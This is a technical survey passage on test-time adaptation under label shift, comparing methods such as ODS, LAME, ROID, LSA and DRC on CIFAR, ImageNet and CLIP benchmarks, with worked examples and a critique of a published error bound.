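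Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured how much rejecting unknown classes reduces accuracy on known ones. They mixed CIFAR-10-C images with equally many corrupted photographs of house numbers. TENT classified 85% of the known images correctly when it rejected nothing. At the entropy threshold with the best average of known-class accuracy and unknown-class rejection, it rejected 60% of the house numbers, but its accuracy on known classes fell to 70%. UniEnt, a method designed for unknown classes, rejected 90% of the house numbers and classified 65% of the known images correctly. Part of the difficulty is that the usual output layer makes the class probabilities sum to one. Using separate probabilities for each class, which can all be low at once, improved TENT's overall separation of known from unknown images with almost no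 loss of accuracy when nothing was rejected.

Filtering also biases the class prior if it removes images of some known classes more often than others. If classes A and B are equally common and a filter wrongly rejects 20% of A images and 40% of B images, 57% of the remaining images from these two classes are A.

A method built for new classes or a new appearance may make the opposite error and react to a change in class proportions alone. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) checks its correction for this error on clean ImageNet images. When the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, the correction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

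Someone who can add inputs to the stream can exploit the same weakness to make A look more common. In a stream with 20% A, the two-class classifier labels 34% of images as A. If this person supplies one input in ten, and the classifier labels all of those inputs A, that share rises to 41% and the estimated prior to 29%. The estimate applies to the whole stream, so it also changes the predictions for everyone else's inputs. With a fixed classifier, the effect fades once the added inputs leave the window, but a self-training model may keep it in its parameters.

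## ODS: tracking the class prior during self-training

ODS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, estimates the class prior from the predictions of a frozen copy of the source model, which can't collapse along with the adapting model. It corrects the errors that noise or fog causes in these predictions by using the features of the adapting model, which has partly adjusted to the corruption. ODS then uses the corrected predictions to weight the training loss and adjust the final output. In the published experiments, most of the gain comes from adjusting the output and little from weighting the loss.

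### Estimating the prior from frozen predictions

Zhou and colleagues start from the inverted confusion matrix but then drop it, arguing that the average prediction of a good model trained on balanced data should be close to the true prior. Balanced training data alone do not ensure this, and the shortcut is exact only for a classifier that makes no mistakes. In the bell-curve example, the equal-share classifier's average prediction is only 72% on a stream with 90% positives.

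ODS instead smooths the predictions over similar images, so that a doubtful image can borrow evidence from clearer neighbours. The update comes from LAME, which Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, proposed as a complete method for correcting the outputs of a frozen model. Let $p_0(k|x_i)$ be the source model's probability of class $k$ for image $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$. LAME looks for new label probabilities $z_i$ that minimise

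$$\sum_i \text{KL}\bigl(z_i \,\|\, p_0(\cdot|x_i)\bigr) - \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, z_i^\top z_j.$$

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps the new probabilities close to the model's. The second favours solutions in which similar images have the same label. To solve this, LAME starts from the model's probabilities and repeats the update

$$z_{ik} \leftarrow \frac{p_0(k|x_i)\,\exp\bigl(\sum_j s_{ij} z_{jk}\bigr)}{\sum_{k'} p_0(k'|x_i)\,\exp\bigl(\sum_j s_{ij} z_{jk'}\bigr)}$$

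until the values settle. If the matrix of similarities is positive semi-definite, no repetition can make the objective worse.

LAME measures similarity with the frozen model's features, whereas ODS uses the adapting model's features. Generalised label shift motivates this choice. If adaptation finds features in which each class keeps its distribution, neighbours in those features should usually share a class. However, the tracker then depends on the self-training it is meant to guide. If the adapting model collapses and its features for different classes merge, images of different classes become neighbours.

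Once the probabilities have settled, ODS adds the most probable class of each image to a queue as a hard label. The queue holds 20 labels per class, so 200 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CIFAR-100, or about 3 and 31 batches of 64 images. The estimated prior $w$ is the share of each class in the queue. Because it is based on counts of predicted labels, it is still biased wherever smoothing fails to correct the mistakes. The queue length is fixed, and a longer queue would make the estimate less noisy but slower to follow changes in the prior.

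### LAME on its own

Boudiaf and colleagues designed LAME as a cautious alternative to updating a model. It carries nothing over from one batch to the next, and only the similarity measure needs tuning. They chose one group of settings for each method on 12 validation scenarios, then tested those settings on seven others. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, average accuracy was 52.1% without adaptation, 49.7% with TENT and 55.7% with LAME. LAME gained 6.7 points on average when the images arrived in runs. It didn't help on shuffled streams with no change in class proportions, and in the worst case it lost about half a point. It took about half as much time and memory as TENT.

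In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) found much larger losses on balanced, shuffled streams. LAME raised the source model's error from 43.5% to 64.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 46.4% to 98.5% on CIFAR-100-C. They attribute this to LAME's tendency to predict only a few classes in each batch. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the harm depended on the corruption. LAME barely changed the error on brightened images (41.3% to 41.6%) but raised it from 83.5% to 99.9% on images with snow. Smoothing apparently amplifies a skew already present in the source model's predictions.

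This behaviour can help or hurt on streams with a single class. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports a test on such streams from ImageNet, where the source model got 70.8% of uncorrupted images right. LAME raised this by 29.2 points, to 100%, while TENT lowered it by 70.0 points. At the highest level of corruption, LAME's average accuracy was 31%, compared with 14% for the source model, but its standard deviation was 47 points. The paper gives similar spreads at the intermediate levels. These spreads are about what we would expect if LAME got every image right in some streams and every image wrong in the others, depending on which class the source model favoured at the start.

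### Three images through ODS

ODS trains the adapting model by minimising entropy, with a weight $v_k$ for each class:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k v_k\, p_t(k|x_i)\log p_t(k|x_i), \qquad v_k = \frac{1-w_k}{\sum_j (1-w_j)}.$$

Here $p_t$ denotes the adapting model's probabilities. The final output combines these with the smoothed label probabilities:

$$y_{ik} = \frac{\sqrt{z_{ik}\,p_t(k|x_i)}}{\sum_{k'}\sqrt{z_{ik'}\,p_t(k'|x_i)}}.$$

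In terms of log-odds, the output is the average of the two sets of predictions.

Suppose that image 1 shows a deer clearly, image 2 shows a blurred deer, and image 3 shows a fox. The adapting model's features give the two deer a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the fox. For simplicity, we leave out each image's similarity to itself. Image 1 has probabilities of 0.9 for deer and 0.1 for fox, but the source model gives image 2 a probability of only 0.4 for deer. In the first round of smoothing, image 2 scores $0.4 \times e^{0.9} = 0.98$ for deer and $0.6 \times e^{0.1} = 0.66$ for fox. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 raises its probability of deer to 0.60, and further rounds bring it to 0.61.

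| Image | Source model | After smoothing | Adapting model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clear deer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 2, blurred deer | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 3, fox | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

All the numbers are probabilities of deer. The tracker adds the labels deer, deer and fox to the queue, whereas the source model alone would have given deer, fox and fox. The output for image 2 is also correct, although both models misclassified that image.

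Training doesn't benefit from this correction. The loss uses the adapting model's deer probability of 0.45 for image 2, so it pushes the image further towards fox even though ODS's final prediction is deer. The smoothed labels affect learning only through the class weights. If the queue holds 32 deer and 8 foxes, those weights are 0.2 for deer and 0.8 for fox. The weighted entropy then peaks at a deer probability of 0.59 instead of 0.50, so training pushes any image below 0.59 towards fox. This counteracts a drift towards the common class, but it also causes the model to misclassify some uncertain deer as foxes.

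The estimated prior $w$ does not appear in the formula for the output, but the class mix of the batch still affects it through the neighbours. Suppose an image has five neighbours with a similarity of 1, and their predictions average 80% deer. Smoothing adds 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 to its log-odds of deer, and averaging with the adapting model halves this to 1.5. Prior correction for a stream with 80% deer would add ln 4, or 1.39. The two numbers are close only by chance, since ten such neighbours would double the first and leave the second unchanged. Smoothing therefore favours common classes, as prior correction does, but how strongly depends on the number and similarity of the neighbours.

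### How weak the loss weights are

With two classes, weights of $1-w$ balance the classes, because each class's weight is the other's share. With more classes, they leave much of the imbalance in place. If one of ten classes is ten times as common as each of the others, its share is 10/19 and theirs are 1/19. The weights are then 9/19 and 18/19, so an example from a rare class counts only twice as much as one from the common class. The common class still contributes five times as much to the loss as each rare class, compared with ten times before weighting. Weights of $1/w$, as in DELTA, would make the contributions equal.

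With 100 classes, the weights hardly differ. In the CIFAR-100 test with the strongest shift, Zhou and colleagues make two groups of five classes ten times as common as the rest, so a common class has a share of 5.3% and a rare one 0.5%. Their weights are proportional to 0.947 and 0.995, a difference of 5%. Zhou and colleagues also tried a convex and a concave function in place of $1-w$ and found no significant difference.

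### The error bound

Zhou and colleagues motivate ODS with a theorem about prior correction. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the model's error on the source data before correction, and $\varepsilon_t$ its error on the stream after correction with the estimate $w$. If $q$ is the true prior and $K$ the number of classes, the theorem states that

$$|\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_t| \le C\,B\sum_k\left|1-\frac{q_k}{w_k}\right| + 2(K-1)\,\Delta.$$

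$B$ is the error rate of the worst class on the source data. $\Delta$, the conditional error gap, is the largest change in the rate at which the model mistakes one particular class for another. The constant $C$ depends on the source prior, and the proof gives $C = 1/K$ for balanced source data. The first term is meant to show the value of an accurate prior, and the second is meant to show the value of features that keep the classes' error rates stable.

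The theorem is false as stated. With an exact prior and unchanged error rates, both terms are zero, which would imply that the error on the stream equals the error on the source data. In the bell-curve example, the classifier's error is 15.9% on equally common classes, but 7.0% on a stream with 90% positives after correction with the true prior. The proof assumes that correction multiplies the chance of predicting each class by the ratio of its new share to its old one. For the positive class this ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which can produce probabilities above 1. The next step then wrongly inverts the ratio.

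Even if a repaired proof gave the same formula, the bound would seldom be informative. With ten classes and a worst-class error of 20%, if a class makes up 5% of the stream and the tracker estimates 0.1%, that class alone adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 49 = 0.98 to the bound, which is almost the largest possible difference between two error rates. As the estimate approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, whereas never predicting the class would lower accuracy by at most 5 points. In a queue of 200 labels, the estimate drops from 0.5% to zero when the last label of a class leaves the queue, and the bound then becomes infinite if the class is still present in the stream.

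The second term has a similar problem. For ten classes it equals $18\Delta$, which exceeds 1 when $\Delta$ is above 1/18, or 5.6 percentage points. For 100 classes the threshold is about half a percentage point. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a model adapted with *NOTE* labelled 11% of airplanes as frogs. Unless the source model already made this mistake on more than 5% of clean airplanes, the bound is uninformative. The bound applies to direct prior correction, not to the averaged output that ODS normally uses.

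### The test streams

All the experiments use a ResNet18 and the corrupted CIFAR images at the highest severity. Each method processes the 15 corruptions one after another in batches of 64 without a reset, and the results are averages over five runs. On CIFAR-10, one class is 2, 5 or 10 times as frequent as the others. This class is airplane during the noise corruptions, automobile during blur, ship during weather effects and truck during the digital corruptions. The common class is always a vehicle, and the prior changes only three times in the stream.

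The test stream also seems to get shorter as the shift gets stronger. Each corruption has 10,000 images when the classes are balanced, but Zhou and colleagues report timings for 1,900. That is the number left at tenfold imbalance if the common class keeps its 1,000 test images and the other nine keep 100 each. A shorter stream would explain why TENT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 21.2% without label shift to 53.0% at tenfold imbalance, since TENT has less time to collapse. Differences between the shift levels therefore reflect both the class mix and the number of updates.

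Zhou and colleagues add ODS to TENT, *NOTE* and CoTTA. CoTTA is the strongest of these on a balanced CIFAR-10 stream, but it also requires the most computation. It updates all the model's parameters and, when needed, runs the teacher on 32 altered copies of an image. In the timing test, CoTTA took 0.91 seconds, compared with 0.10 for *NOTE* and 0.12 for *NOTE* with ODS.

CoTTA's success also depends on the setting. Marsden and colleagues measured an error of 16.5% on balanced CIFAR-10-C, close to the best in their tests. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, its error averaged 77.0%, compared with 60.2% for the source model, and varied greatly between runs. When they alternated corrupted ImageNet images with clean ones, CoTTA's error on the clean images rose after each corruption, so resetting randomly chosen parameters to their original values did not prevent forgetting.

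### Results

The table gives percentage accuracy. Where there are two figures, the second is with ODS.

| Method | No label shift | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: source model | 56.5 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 55.8 |
| Batch statistics | 79.0 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 60.7 |
| LAME | 79.2 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 68.2 |
| TENT | 53.0 / 60.8 | 68.9 / 69.0 | 66.9 / 73.6 | 56.2 / 66.0 |
| CoTTA | 82.3 / 82.1 | 81.8 / 82.1 | 73.6 / 79.7 | 60.6 / 74.7 |
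| *NOTE* | 80.0 / 81.9 | 78.8 / 81.1 | 78.0 / 80.4 | 77.2 / 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100: source model | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Batch statistics | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| *NOTE* | 52.5 / 57.7 | 50.3 / 56.9 | 48.4 / 56.4 | 47.1 / 55.8 |

At tenfold imbalance on CIFAR-10, ODS raised the accuracy of *NOTE* from 77.18% to 80.67%, CoTTA from 60.58% to 74.72% and TENT from 56.18% to 66.03%. (The paper's text puts the gain over *NOTE* at 3.71 points, but its table gives 3.49.) *NOTE* with ODS was the most accurate combination at fivefold and tenfold imbalance. At twofold imbalance, CoTTA was more accurate than *NOTE*, both with and without ODS.

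On CIFAR-100 at tenfold imbalance, ODS improves on *NOTE* by 8.8 points, partly because *NOTE* alone did worse there than simply updating the normalisation statistics. The gain over TENT, the best method without ODS on that stream, is 2.9 points.

According to Zhou and colleagues, a limitation of ODS is that it doesn't give the best accuracy when there is no label shift. This is true on CIFAR-10, where CoTTA alone was best by a small margin, but on CIFAR-100 NOTE with ODS was the best method even without label shift.

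Even without label shift, ODS added 1.8 points to *NOTE* on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100, more than half its gain on each dataset at tenfold imbalance. Since there was no change in class proportions to track, these gains probably come from combining two models and using evidence from neighbouring images, which can improve predictions whatever the class mix. With CoTTA on CIFAR-10, however, ODS had no effect without label shift but added 14 points at tenfold imbalance, where CoTTA's own accuracy was about the same as with batch statistics alone.

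ODS does not prevent collapse. On JPEG compression, the last corruption in the balanced CIFAR-100 stream, TENT's accuracy was 3.0% without ODS and 5.0% with it, compared with 44.3% for the frozen source model. The averaging favours a very confident model. If the smoothed probability of deer is 0.9 but a collapsed model assigns 0.999 to fox, the output probability of fox is still 0.91. The collapsed model's features may also have made the neighbours less reliable.

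### Does better tracking help?

Zhou and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimated prior from the true one on the CIFAR-10 stream with tenfold imbalance. With the same queue for every method, the average was 0.066 for *NOTE* with ODS, 0.135 for *NOTE* alone and 0.134 for LAME. Sampling error alone would give about 0.02 even with 200 correct labels, so ODS removed well over half of the avoidable error. A longer queue would have been more accurate still, because the prior stays fixed for thousands of images. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tracking a prior that changes quickly.

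The better estimate did little to improve learning. The next table shows the effect of adding the two parts of ODS one after the other, again on CIFAR-10 at tenfold imbalance.

| | TENT | CoTTA | *NOTE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 56.18 | 60.58 | 77.18 |
| With tracking and loss weights | 58.95 | 60.65 | 77.20 |
| With the changed output as well | 66.03 | 74.72 | 80.67 |

The loss weights raised accuracy by 0.02 points for *NOTE*, 0.07 for CoTTA and 2.77 for TENT, though TENT's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.13 points. Zhou and colleagues explain that *NOTE* and CoTTA already have protection against uneven streams, such as *NOTE*'s balanced memory, while TENT has none. The gains for *NOTE* and CoTTA are probably also small because the weights remove only half of a tenfold imbalance.

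ODS gains little from using the prior to improve the model's learning. The changed output accounts for 3.47 of the 3.49 points gained with NOTE, 14.07 of 14.14 with CoTTA and 7.08 of 9.85 with TENT. Learning still matters indirectly, because the output uses the adapting model's predictions and features.

The gain over *NOTE* doesn't seem to come from favouring common classes either. In the published confusion matrices, which cover the whole CIFAR-10 stream at tenfold imbalance, ODS raised average recall from 75% to 79% across the ten classes and from 73% to 77% across the six animal classes, which were rare throughout. Prior correction would normally lower the recall of rare classes.

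Zhou and colleagues also applied LAME directly to *NOTE*'s predictions. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at twofold imbalance and 1.2 at fivefold, but raised it by 1.3 at tenfold. ODS did better at every level, so smoothing alone doesn't explain its gain. ODS instead smooths the frozen model's predictions, then averages them with the adapting model's. Averaging the two models' predictions without smoothing over neighbours would show how much the smoothing adds, but Zhou and colleagues don't report this.

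### Using the prior directly

The tracked prior can also correct the predictions in the usual way, by multiplying the adapting model's probabilities by $w$. With *NOTE* at tenfold imbalance, this gave 79.50%, compared with 77.20% for tracking and loss weights alone and 80.67% for the neighbour-based output, so it achieved about two-thirds of the neighbour-based output's gain. Zhou and colleagues prefer the neighbour-based output because direct correction is sensitive to errors in $w$, especially with many classes.

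ROID, the method of Marsden and colleagues, deals with such errors more simply. It averages the adapting model's probabilities over the current batch and smooths this average $\hat p$ towards equal shares:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{\hat p_k + a}{1 + aK}, \qquad a = \frac{\max(1/N,\,1/K)}{\max_k \hat p_k},$$

where $N$ is the batch size and $K$ the number of classes. It then multiplies the output probabilities by $\bar p$ and rescales them. There is no queue, no second model and no comparison of neighbours, and the correction has no effect on training.

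The smoothing is strong when the batch looks balanced and weaker when one class dominates. For example, if a batch of 64 images with ten classes gives one class an average probability of 10/19 and each of the others 1/19, then $a$ is 0.19 and the smoothed shares are 24.7% and 8.4%. The correction then favours the common class by a factor of 3 instead of 10. Even if the batch average gives one class all the probability, the factor is only 11, so strong evidence for another class can still outweigh it.

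ROID takes this prior from the adapting model's own average prediction, so it tries to keep that model balanced. It gives more weight in the loss to confident predictions that differ from the recent average, and after each update it moves the parameters 1% of the way back to the source model. For the prior correction, it then assumes that the prior implicit in the model's outputs is uniform.

Marsden and colleagues measured the effect of the correction by adding it last. The table gives the average error in percent.

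| Stream | Without prior correction | With prior correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, one corruption or style at a time | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Shuffled, all mixed | 46.0 | 45.9 |
| In runs, one corruption or style at a time | 45.7 | 26.8 |
| In runs, all mixed | 43.8 | 23.5 |

Since the correction changes only the output, the gains of about 19 and 20 points do not come from better learning. The shuffled streams show that the smoothing prevents harm when the classes are well mixed. But the streams in which classes arrive in runs are extreme. In the first kind, the images are sorted by class, so a batch contains very few classes and almost any reasonable estimate of its prior helps. These tests do not show how ROID would handle a lasting tenfold imbalance in random order, and Marsden and colleagues did not compare it with ODS.

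They did compare ROID with LAME, which relies on the same runs. ROID had the lower error on three of five datasets when the images were sorted by class. With a Swin transformer on ImageNet-D109, a collection of photographs, sketches and other styles, their errors were almost equal, at 30.6% for ROID and 30.4% for LAME. On the shuffled version of that stream, LAME's error was 86.3% and ROID's was 45.1%. Both methods use the class mix of a single batch, but ROID's correction weakens when the batch looks balanced, while LAME's smoothing does not.

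### An independent test of ODS

Jang and Chung tested ODS with TENT while evaluating DART. They used a larger network, batches of 200 and class frequencies that fell gradually from the most common class to the rarest. On CIFAR-10-C, ODS slightly lowered TENT's accuracy on the even stream but raised it by 6.1 points at hundredfold imbalance. The gain grew with imbalance, as in the original results. At hundredfold imbalance, TENT with ODS was still 3.3 points less accurate than *NOTE* without ODS. Jang and Chung did not test *NOTE* with ODS, the combination that did best in the original study.

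The gain was larger on the uncorrupted images of CIFAR-10.1. At hundredfold imbalance, ODS raised TENT's accuracy from 64.6% to 81.0%. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to adaptation, but the unadapted source model was still better, at 88.3%. We would expect this result from averaging an accurate frozen model with one that adaptation has made worse.

ODS helped less on datasets whose class proportions differ naturally. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, it raised TENT's accuracy from 76.8% to 77.4%. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, it raised TENT's accuracy from 60.9% to 62.1%. DELTA, which does not correct the output for the prior, scored about a point higher than TENT with ODS on both datasets, at 78.2% and 63.1%.

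## Models whose training prior is unknown

ODS and most of the trackers start from a classifier trained on the stream's own classes, so we know the old prior in the correction formula or can count it from the training labels. Many current models have no such prior, because they learn from text or captioned images and the user names the classes only when using the model. Their predictions still favour some classes over others, as if they had learned a class prior, but we don't know that prior and have no training labels to count it from.

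CLIP is the usual example for images. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on a huge collection of captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings (lists of numbers). To classify an image, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a deer", and CLIP compares the image with every description. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, write the resulting probability as

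$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(f(x), t_y)/\gamma\bigr)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\bigl(\cos(f(x), t_{y'})/\gamma\bigr)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the image, $t_y$ is the embedding of the description of class $y$, and $\gamma$ is a temperature learned in training.

CLIP's temperature can be as low as 0.01. At that temperature, rewording a class description so that its similarity to every image rises by 0.01 multiplies the odds of that class by $e$, about 2.7. Changing the class prior also multiplies the odds by a constant, so the wording of a description can have the same effect as a class prior.

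### Dividing by the estimated prior

Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, assume that CLIP's training prior is uniform. Their method, LSA, then estimates the prior of the stream by expectation-maximisation (EM). After image $t$ of a stream of $N$ images, it repeats the update

$$\pi_j \leftarrow \lambda_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{t} g_{ij} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\frac{\alpha_j-1}{\sum_l(\alpha_l-1)}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t}{N}\,\lambda_0,$$

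where $g_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ for image $i$, corrected for the current estimate $\pi$. The second term comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha$, which expresses a belief about the class mix before any images arrive. It steadies the estimate early on, and its weight falls as the stream advances.

This schedule requires the length of the stream, which a deployed system seldom knows. The standard weight for a Dirichlet prior, $t/(t+\sum_l(\alpha_l-1))$, does not. The published update also divides the sum over $t$ images by $N$, which further reduces the weight of the data, so halfway through a stream with $\lambda_0=1$, the images determine a third of the estimate instead of half. LSA stores no images, but it keeps all past predictions so that it can rerun EM. For the 50,000 images and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it must store 50 million probabilities.

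The last step is the surprising one. LSA divides CLIP's probabilities by the estimated prior and rescales them:

$$\tilde p(j|x) \propto \frac{p(j|x)}{\pi_j}.$$

Dividing by the estimated prior contradicts the assumptions behind the estimate, because prior correction multiplies by the new prior when the training prior is uniform. Division makes sense if the stream is balanced and the estimate reflects CLIP's bias toward certain classes.

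Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, also divide, but they describe what they remove as the model's preference. Their method, DRC, averages CLIP's predictions over a set of unlabelled images and gives image $i$ the weight

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{H_i}{\log K},$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the prediction and $K$ is the number of classes. Confident predictions therefore count more.

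The bell-curve example shows when division helps. In the first case below, the classes are equally common, but the model behaves as if 90% of inputs were positive. In the second, the model is right for equal classes, but 90% of the stream is positive. Each cell gives the estimated share of positives and the error after dividing by that estimate, assuming unlimited data and no Dirichlet term.

| Estimate used as the divisor | Biased model, balanced stream | Unbiased model, 90% positive stream |
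|---|---|---|
| None | error 28% | error 16% |
| Average prediction | 74%, error 20% | 72%, error 28% |
| Confidence-weighted average, as in DRC | 85%, error 17% | 81%, error 36% |
| EM with a uniform training prior, as in LSA | 91%, error 16% | 90%, error 49% |

On the balanced stream, EM removes almost exactly the right amount of bias. The plain average removes about half of it, and confidence weighting removes more than that because the model is most often confident about the class it favours. On the skewed stream the order reverses, and EM does the most damage even though its estimate of the prior is the most accurate.

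The published tests of both methods resemble the first case. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of every class, and many of the other datasets are balanced or nearly so. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, Han and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.81% to 71.30%, averaged over five random orders. Four other versions of CLIP gained between 2.1 and 2.6 points. On 13 further datasets, the average with ViT-B/16 rose from 65.96% to 67.28%. The change varied by dataset, and with the weaker ResNet-50 version it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points on Caltech to a gain of 8.7 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of ten kinds of land. These results are good evidence that CLIP has class preferences worth removing, but they provide little evidence about label shift because the main experiments include no deliberately uneven stream.

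LSA's lead over its closest competitor, OnZeta, is also uncertain. Qi Qian and Juhua Hu proposed OnZeta in 2024. It estimates the class prior from CLIP's predictions and aligns the class descriptions with the images in the stream. Han and colleagues found that LSA was 0.5 points better on ImageNet and 1.1 points better on the 13-dataset average with ViT-B/16, though their text gives the second figure as 2.02, which does not match their table. On EuroSAT, they measured 40.3% for OnZeta and 45.6% for LSA, but Huang, Chen and colleagues measured 58.0% for OnZeta with seven descriptions per class.

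Seol and colleagues report a larger gain. Dividing by the confidence-weighted average raised accuracy on ten datasets from 64.59% to 68.35%. The complete method, which also shifts the image embeddings, reached 68.72%, so most of the improvement came from the division. They estimated the average on each dataset's validation images, whose class mix should be close to that of the test images.

These studies are hard to compare because their baselines differ. On EuroSAT, unadapted CLIP with the same ViT-B/16 model scores 50.4% in Seol and colleagues' table, which takes the figure from an earlier paper, and 42.0% in the tests of Huang, Chen and colleagues. Different class descriptions probably explain most of this gap, which is larger than nearly all the gains from adaptation.

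### Separating the model's bias from the change in the stream

A second set of unlabelled data, collected before the class mix changed, can help separate the two. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this on models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They define a model's implicit prior as its average prediction on the earlier data, with a small constant added so that no class gets zero. EM then uses this implicit prior in place of the training prior.

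The implicit prior can be far from the true class mix. In a collection of financial news sentences, 59.5% are neutral in tone, but the average prediction for "neutral" is 41.0% with Jev, a commercial model, and 22.7% with Nimble-9B, an open model. In a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, 30.9% are hateful, but the average prediction for "hateful" is between 44% and 58% with Jev, Nimble-9B and a third model, Tev1-4B.

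Using the true class mix of the earlier data as the old prior would be a mistake, because EM would then treat the model's existing bias as a shift, as it does with a biased trained classifier. Iqbal and colleagues compared the implicit and true priors on the financial test set, resampled to random class mixes. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For Jev, this error was 10.7 percentage points without correction, 8.9 with the implicit prior and 17.2 with the true prior.

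EM still loses its guarantee if the model is miscalibrated. Setting the training prior to the model's average prediction ensures only that EM keeps that prior when the class shares have not changed. The proof that EM finds a new prior requires the individual probabilities to be correct. For example, the over-confident classifier in the earlier section on EM gave an exact estimate while the classes stayed equally common, but a wrong one once their shares changed.

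Iqbal and colleagues simulated 150 classes, distorted the correct probabilities, and measured the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the estimated and true priors. The distance was 0.36 without EM and 0.07 with EM on undistorted probabilities. When they made the model under-confident, the distance was 0.09 with the implicit training prior and 0.12 with the true training prior. EM was therefore still useful without its guarantee, at least for these distortions.

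On real data, the benefit was modest. Averaged over 50 class mixes chosen in advance, EM with the implicit prior lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on the financial sentences and 1.8 points on the hate speech data. Over 2,000 mixes, the average reductions were 1.7 and 2.0 points. The error did not change significantly on the three other datasets, where Jev was better calibrated to begin with. When the class mix stayed the same, EM changed the error by less than half a point, so it corrected for the shift but not for Jev's bias. LSA and DRC correct for the bias but not for the shift.

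Another label-free way to find a model's bias is to give it an input without content, such as "N/A", and divide its later predictions by its prediction for that input. On the financial and hate speech data, this lowered the macro-F1 of every model without task training by 8 to 27 points. (Macro-F1 is the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall.) A model's output on an empty input is apparently a poor estimate of its bias on real text.

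### What labels add

Labelled data helped far more than a better prior. The table gives Jev's calibration error in percentage points, averaged over 200 random class mixes.

| Correction | Financial sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 27.1 |
| EM with the implicit prior | 8.9 | 25.4 |
| True new prior over the implicit prior | 6.3 | 18.3 |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 5.4 | 10.0 |
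| Bias-corrected temperature scaling with labels, then EM | 3.8 | 7.1 |

Prior correction left most of the error on the hate speech data even when it used the exact new class proportions, mainly because Jev's probabilities were already wrong before any shift. The simulated shifts changed only the class proportions, so prior correction would probably do worse in a deployment where the texts change too.

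The last two rows required 775 labels for the financial data and 1,921 for the hate speech data. Iqbal and colleagues did not test recalibration with fewer, but a small sample may be enough to reveal a large bias. With 100 random labels, the measured share of neutral sentences has a standard error of about 5 points, while Jev's average is 18.5 points too low.

Fine-tuned on 100 labels, an open language model with 4 billion parameters beat Jev by 8.5 points of macro-F1 on the financial data and 7.0 on the hate speech data. It stayed ahead on both when some of those 100 labels were used to choose the best version of the model. On a task with 150 classes, where Jev was already about 98% accurate, the fine-tuned model only matched it, even with 2,500 labels.

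### Streams sorted by class

The tests so far used random order, where a long average is the best guide to the class mix. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested streams where classes arrive in runs, using TTABC, a benchmark of more than 20 adaptation methods for CLIP in shared code. They created the runs with a Dirichlet distribution, as Gong and colleagues did for *NOTE*. In the most extreme stream, all images of one class arrive before the next class begins.

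Most methods stayed close to unadapted CLIP and did slightly worse as the clustering grew stronger, although the clustering could have helped them a lot. With 50 images per class, a batch of 64 from the sorted stream contains only two or three classes, so a method that identified them could rule out all the others. An average over the whole history does not show which classes are in the current batch.

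Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that CLIP's broad knowledge of the classes protected these methods from collapse. Many of them also leave CLIP's parameters unchanged, which probably helped. TPT tunes the text prompt by minimising entropy on altered copies of each image, and normally resets the prompt after every image. In a test without resets on difficult natural photographs, its accuracy fell from 51% on the first 500 images to 11% on the fourth 500, and eventually to about 3%.

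A further test suggests that wrong predictions are the cause. When Huang, Chen and colleagues used the true labels to select only correctly classified copies for training, accuracy stayed around 60% or higher throughout. Replacing a fifth of those copies with misclassified ones lowered accuracy by a few points, and replacing half lowered it to 2% within 1,000 images.

Two methods, StatA and MOON, did exploit the sorted stream, reaching 53.51% and 71.02% respectively in the extreme case. Both collect a whole batch and then infer all its labels together.

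Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, designed StatA for batches in which most of the named classes may be absent. It describes each class by a bell curve in CLIP's embedding space, centred at first on the text description $t_k$. It then alternates between assigning images to classes and moving the centres:

$$\mu_k = \beta_k v_k + (1-\beta_k)\,t_k, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k+\alpha}.$$

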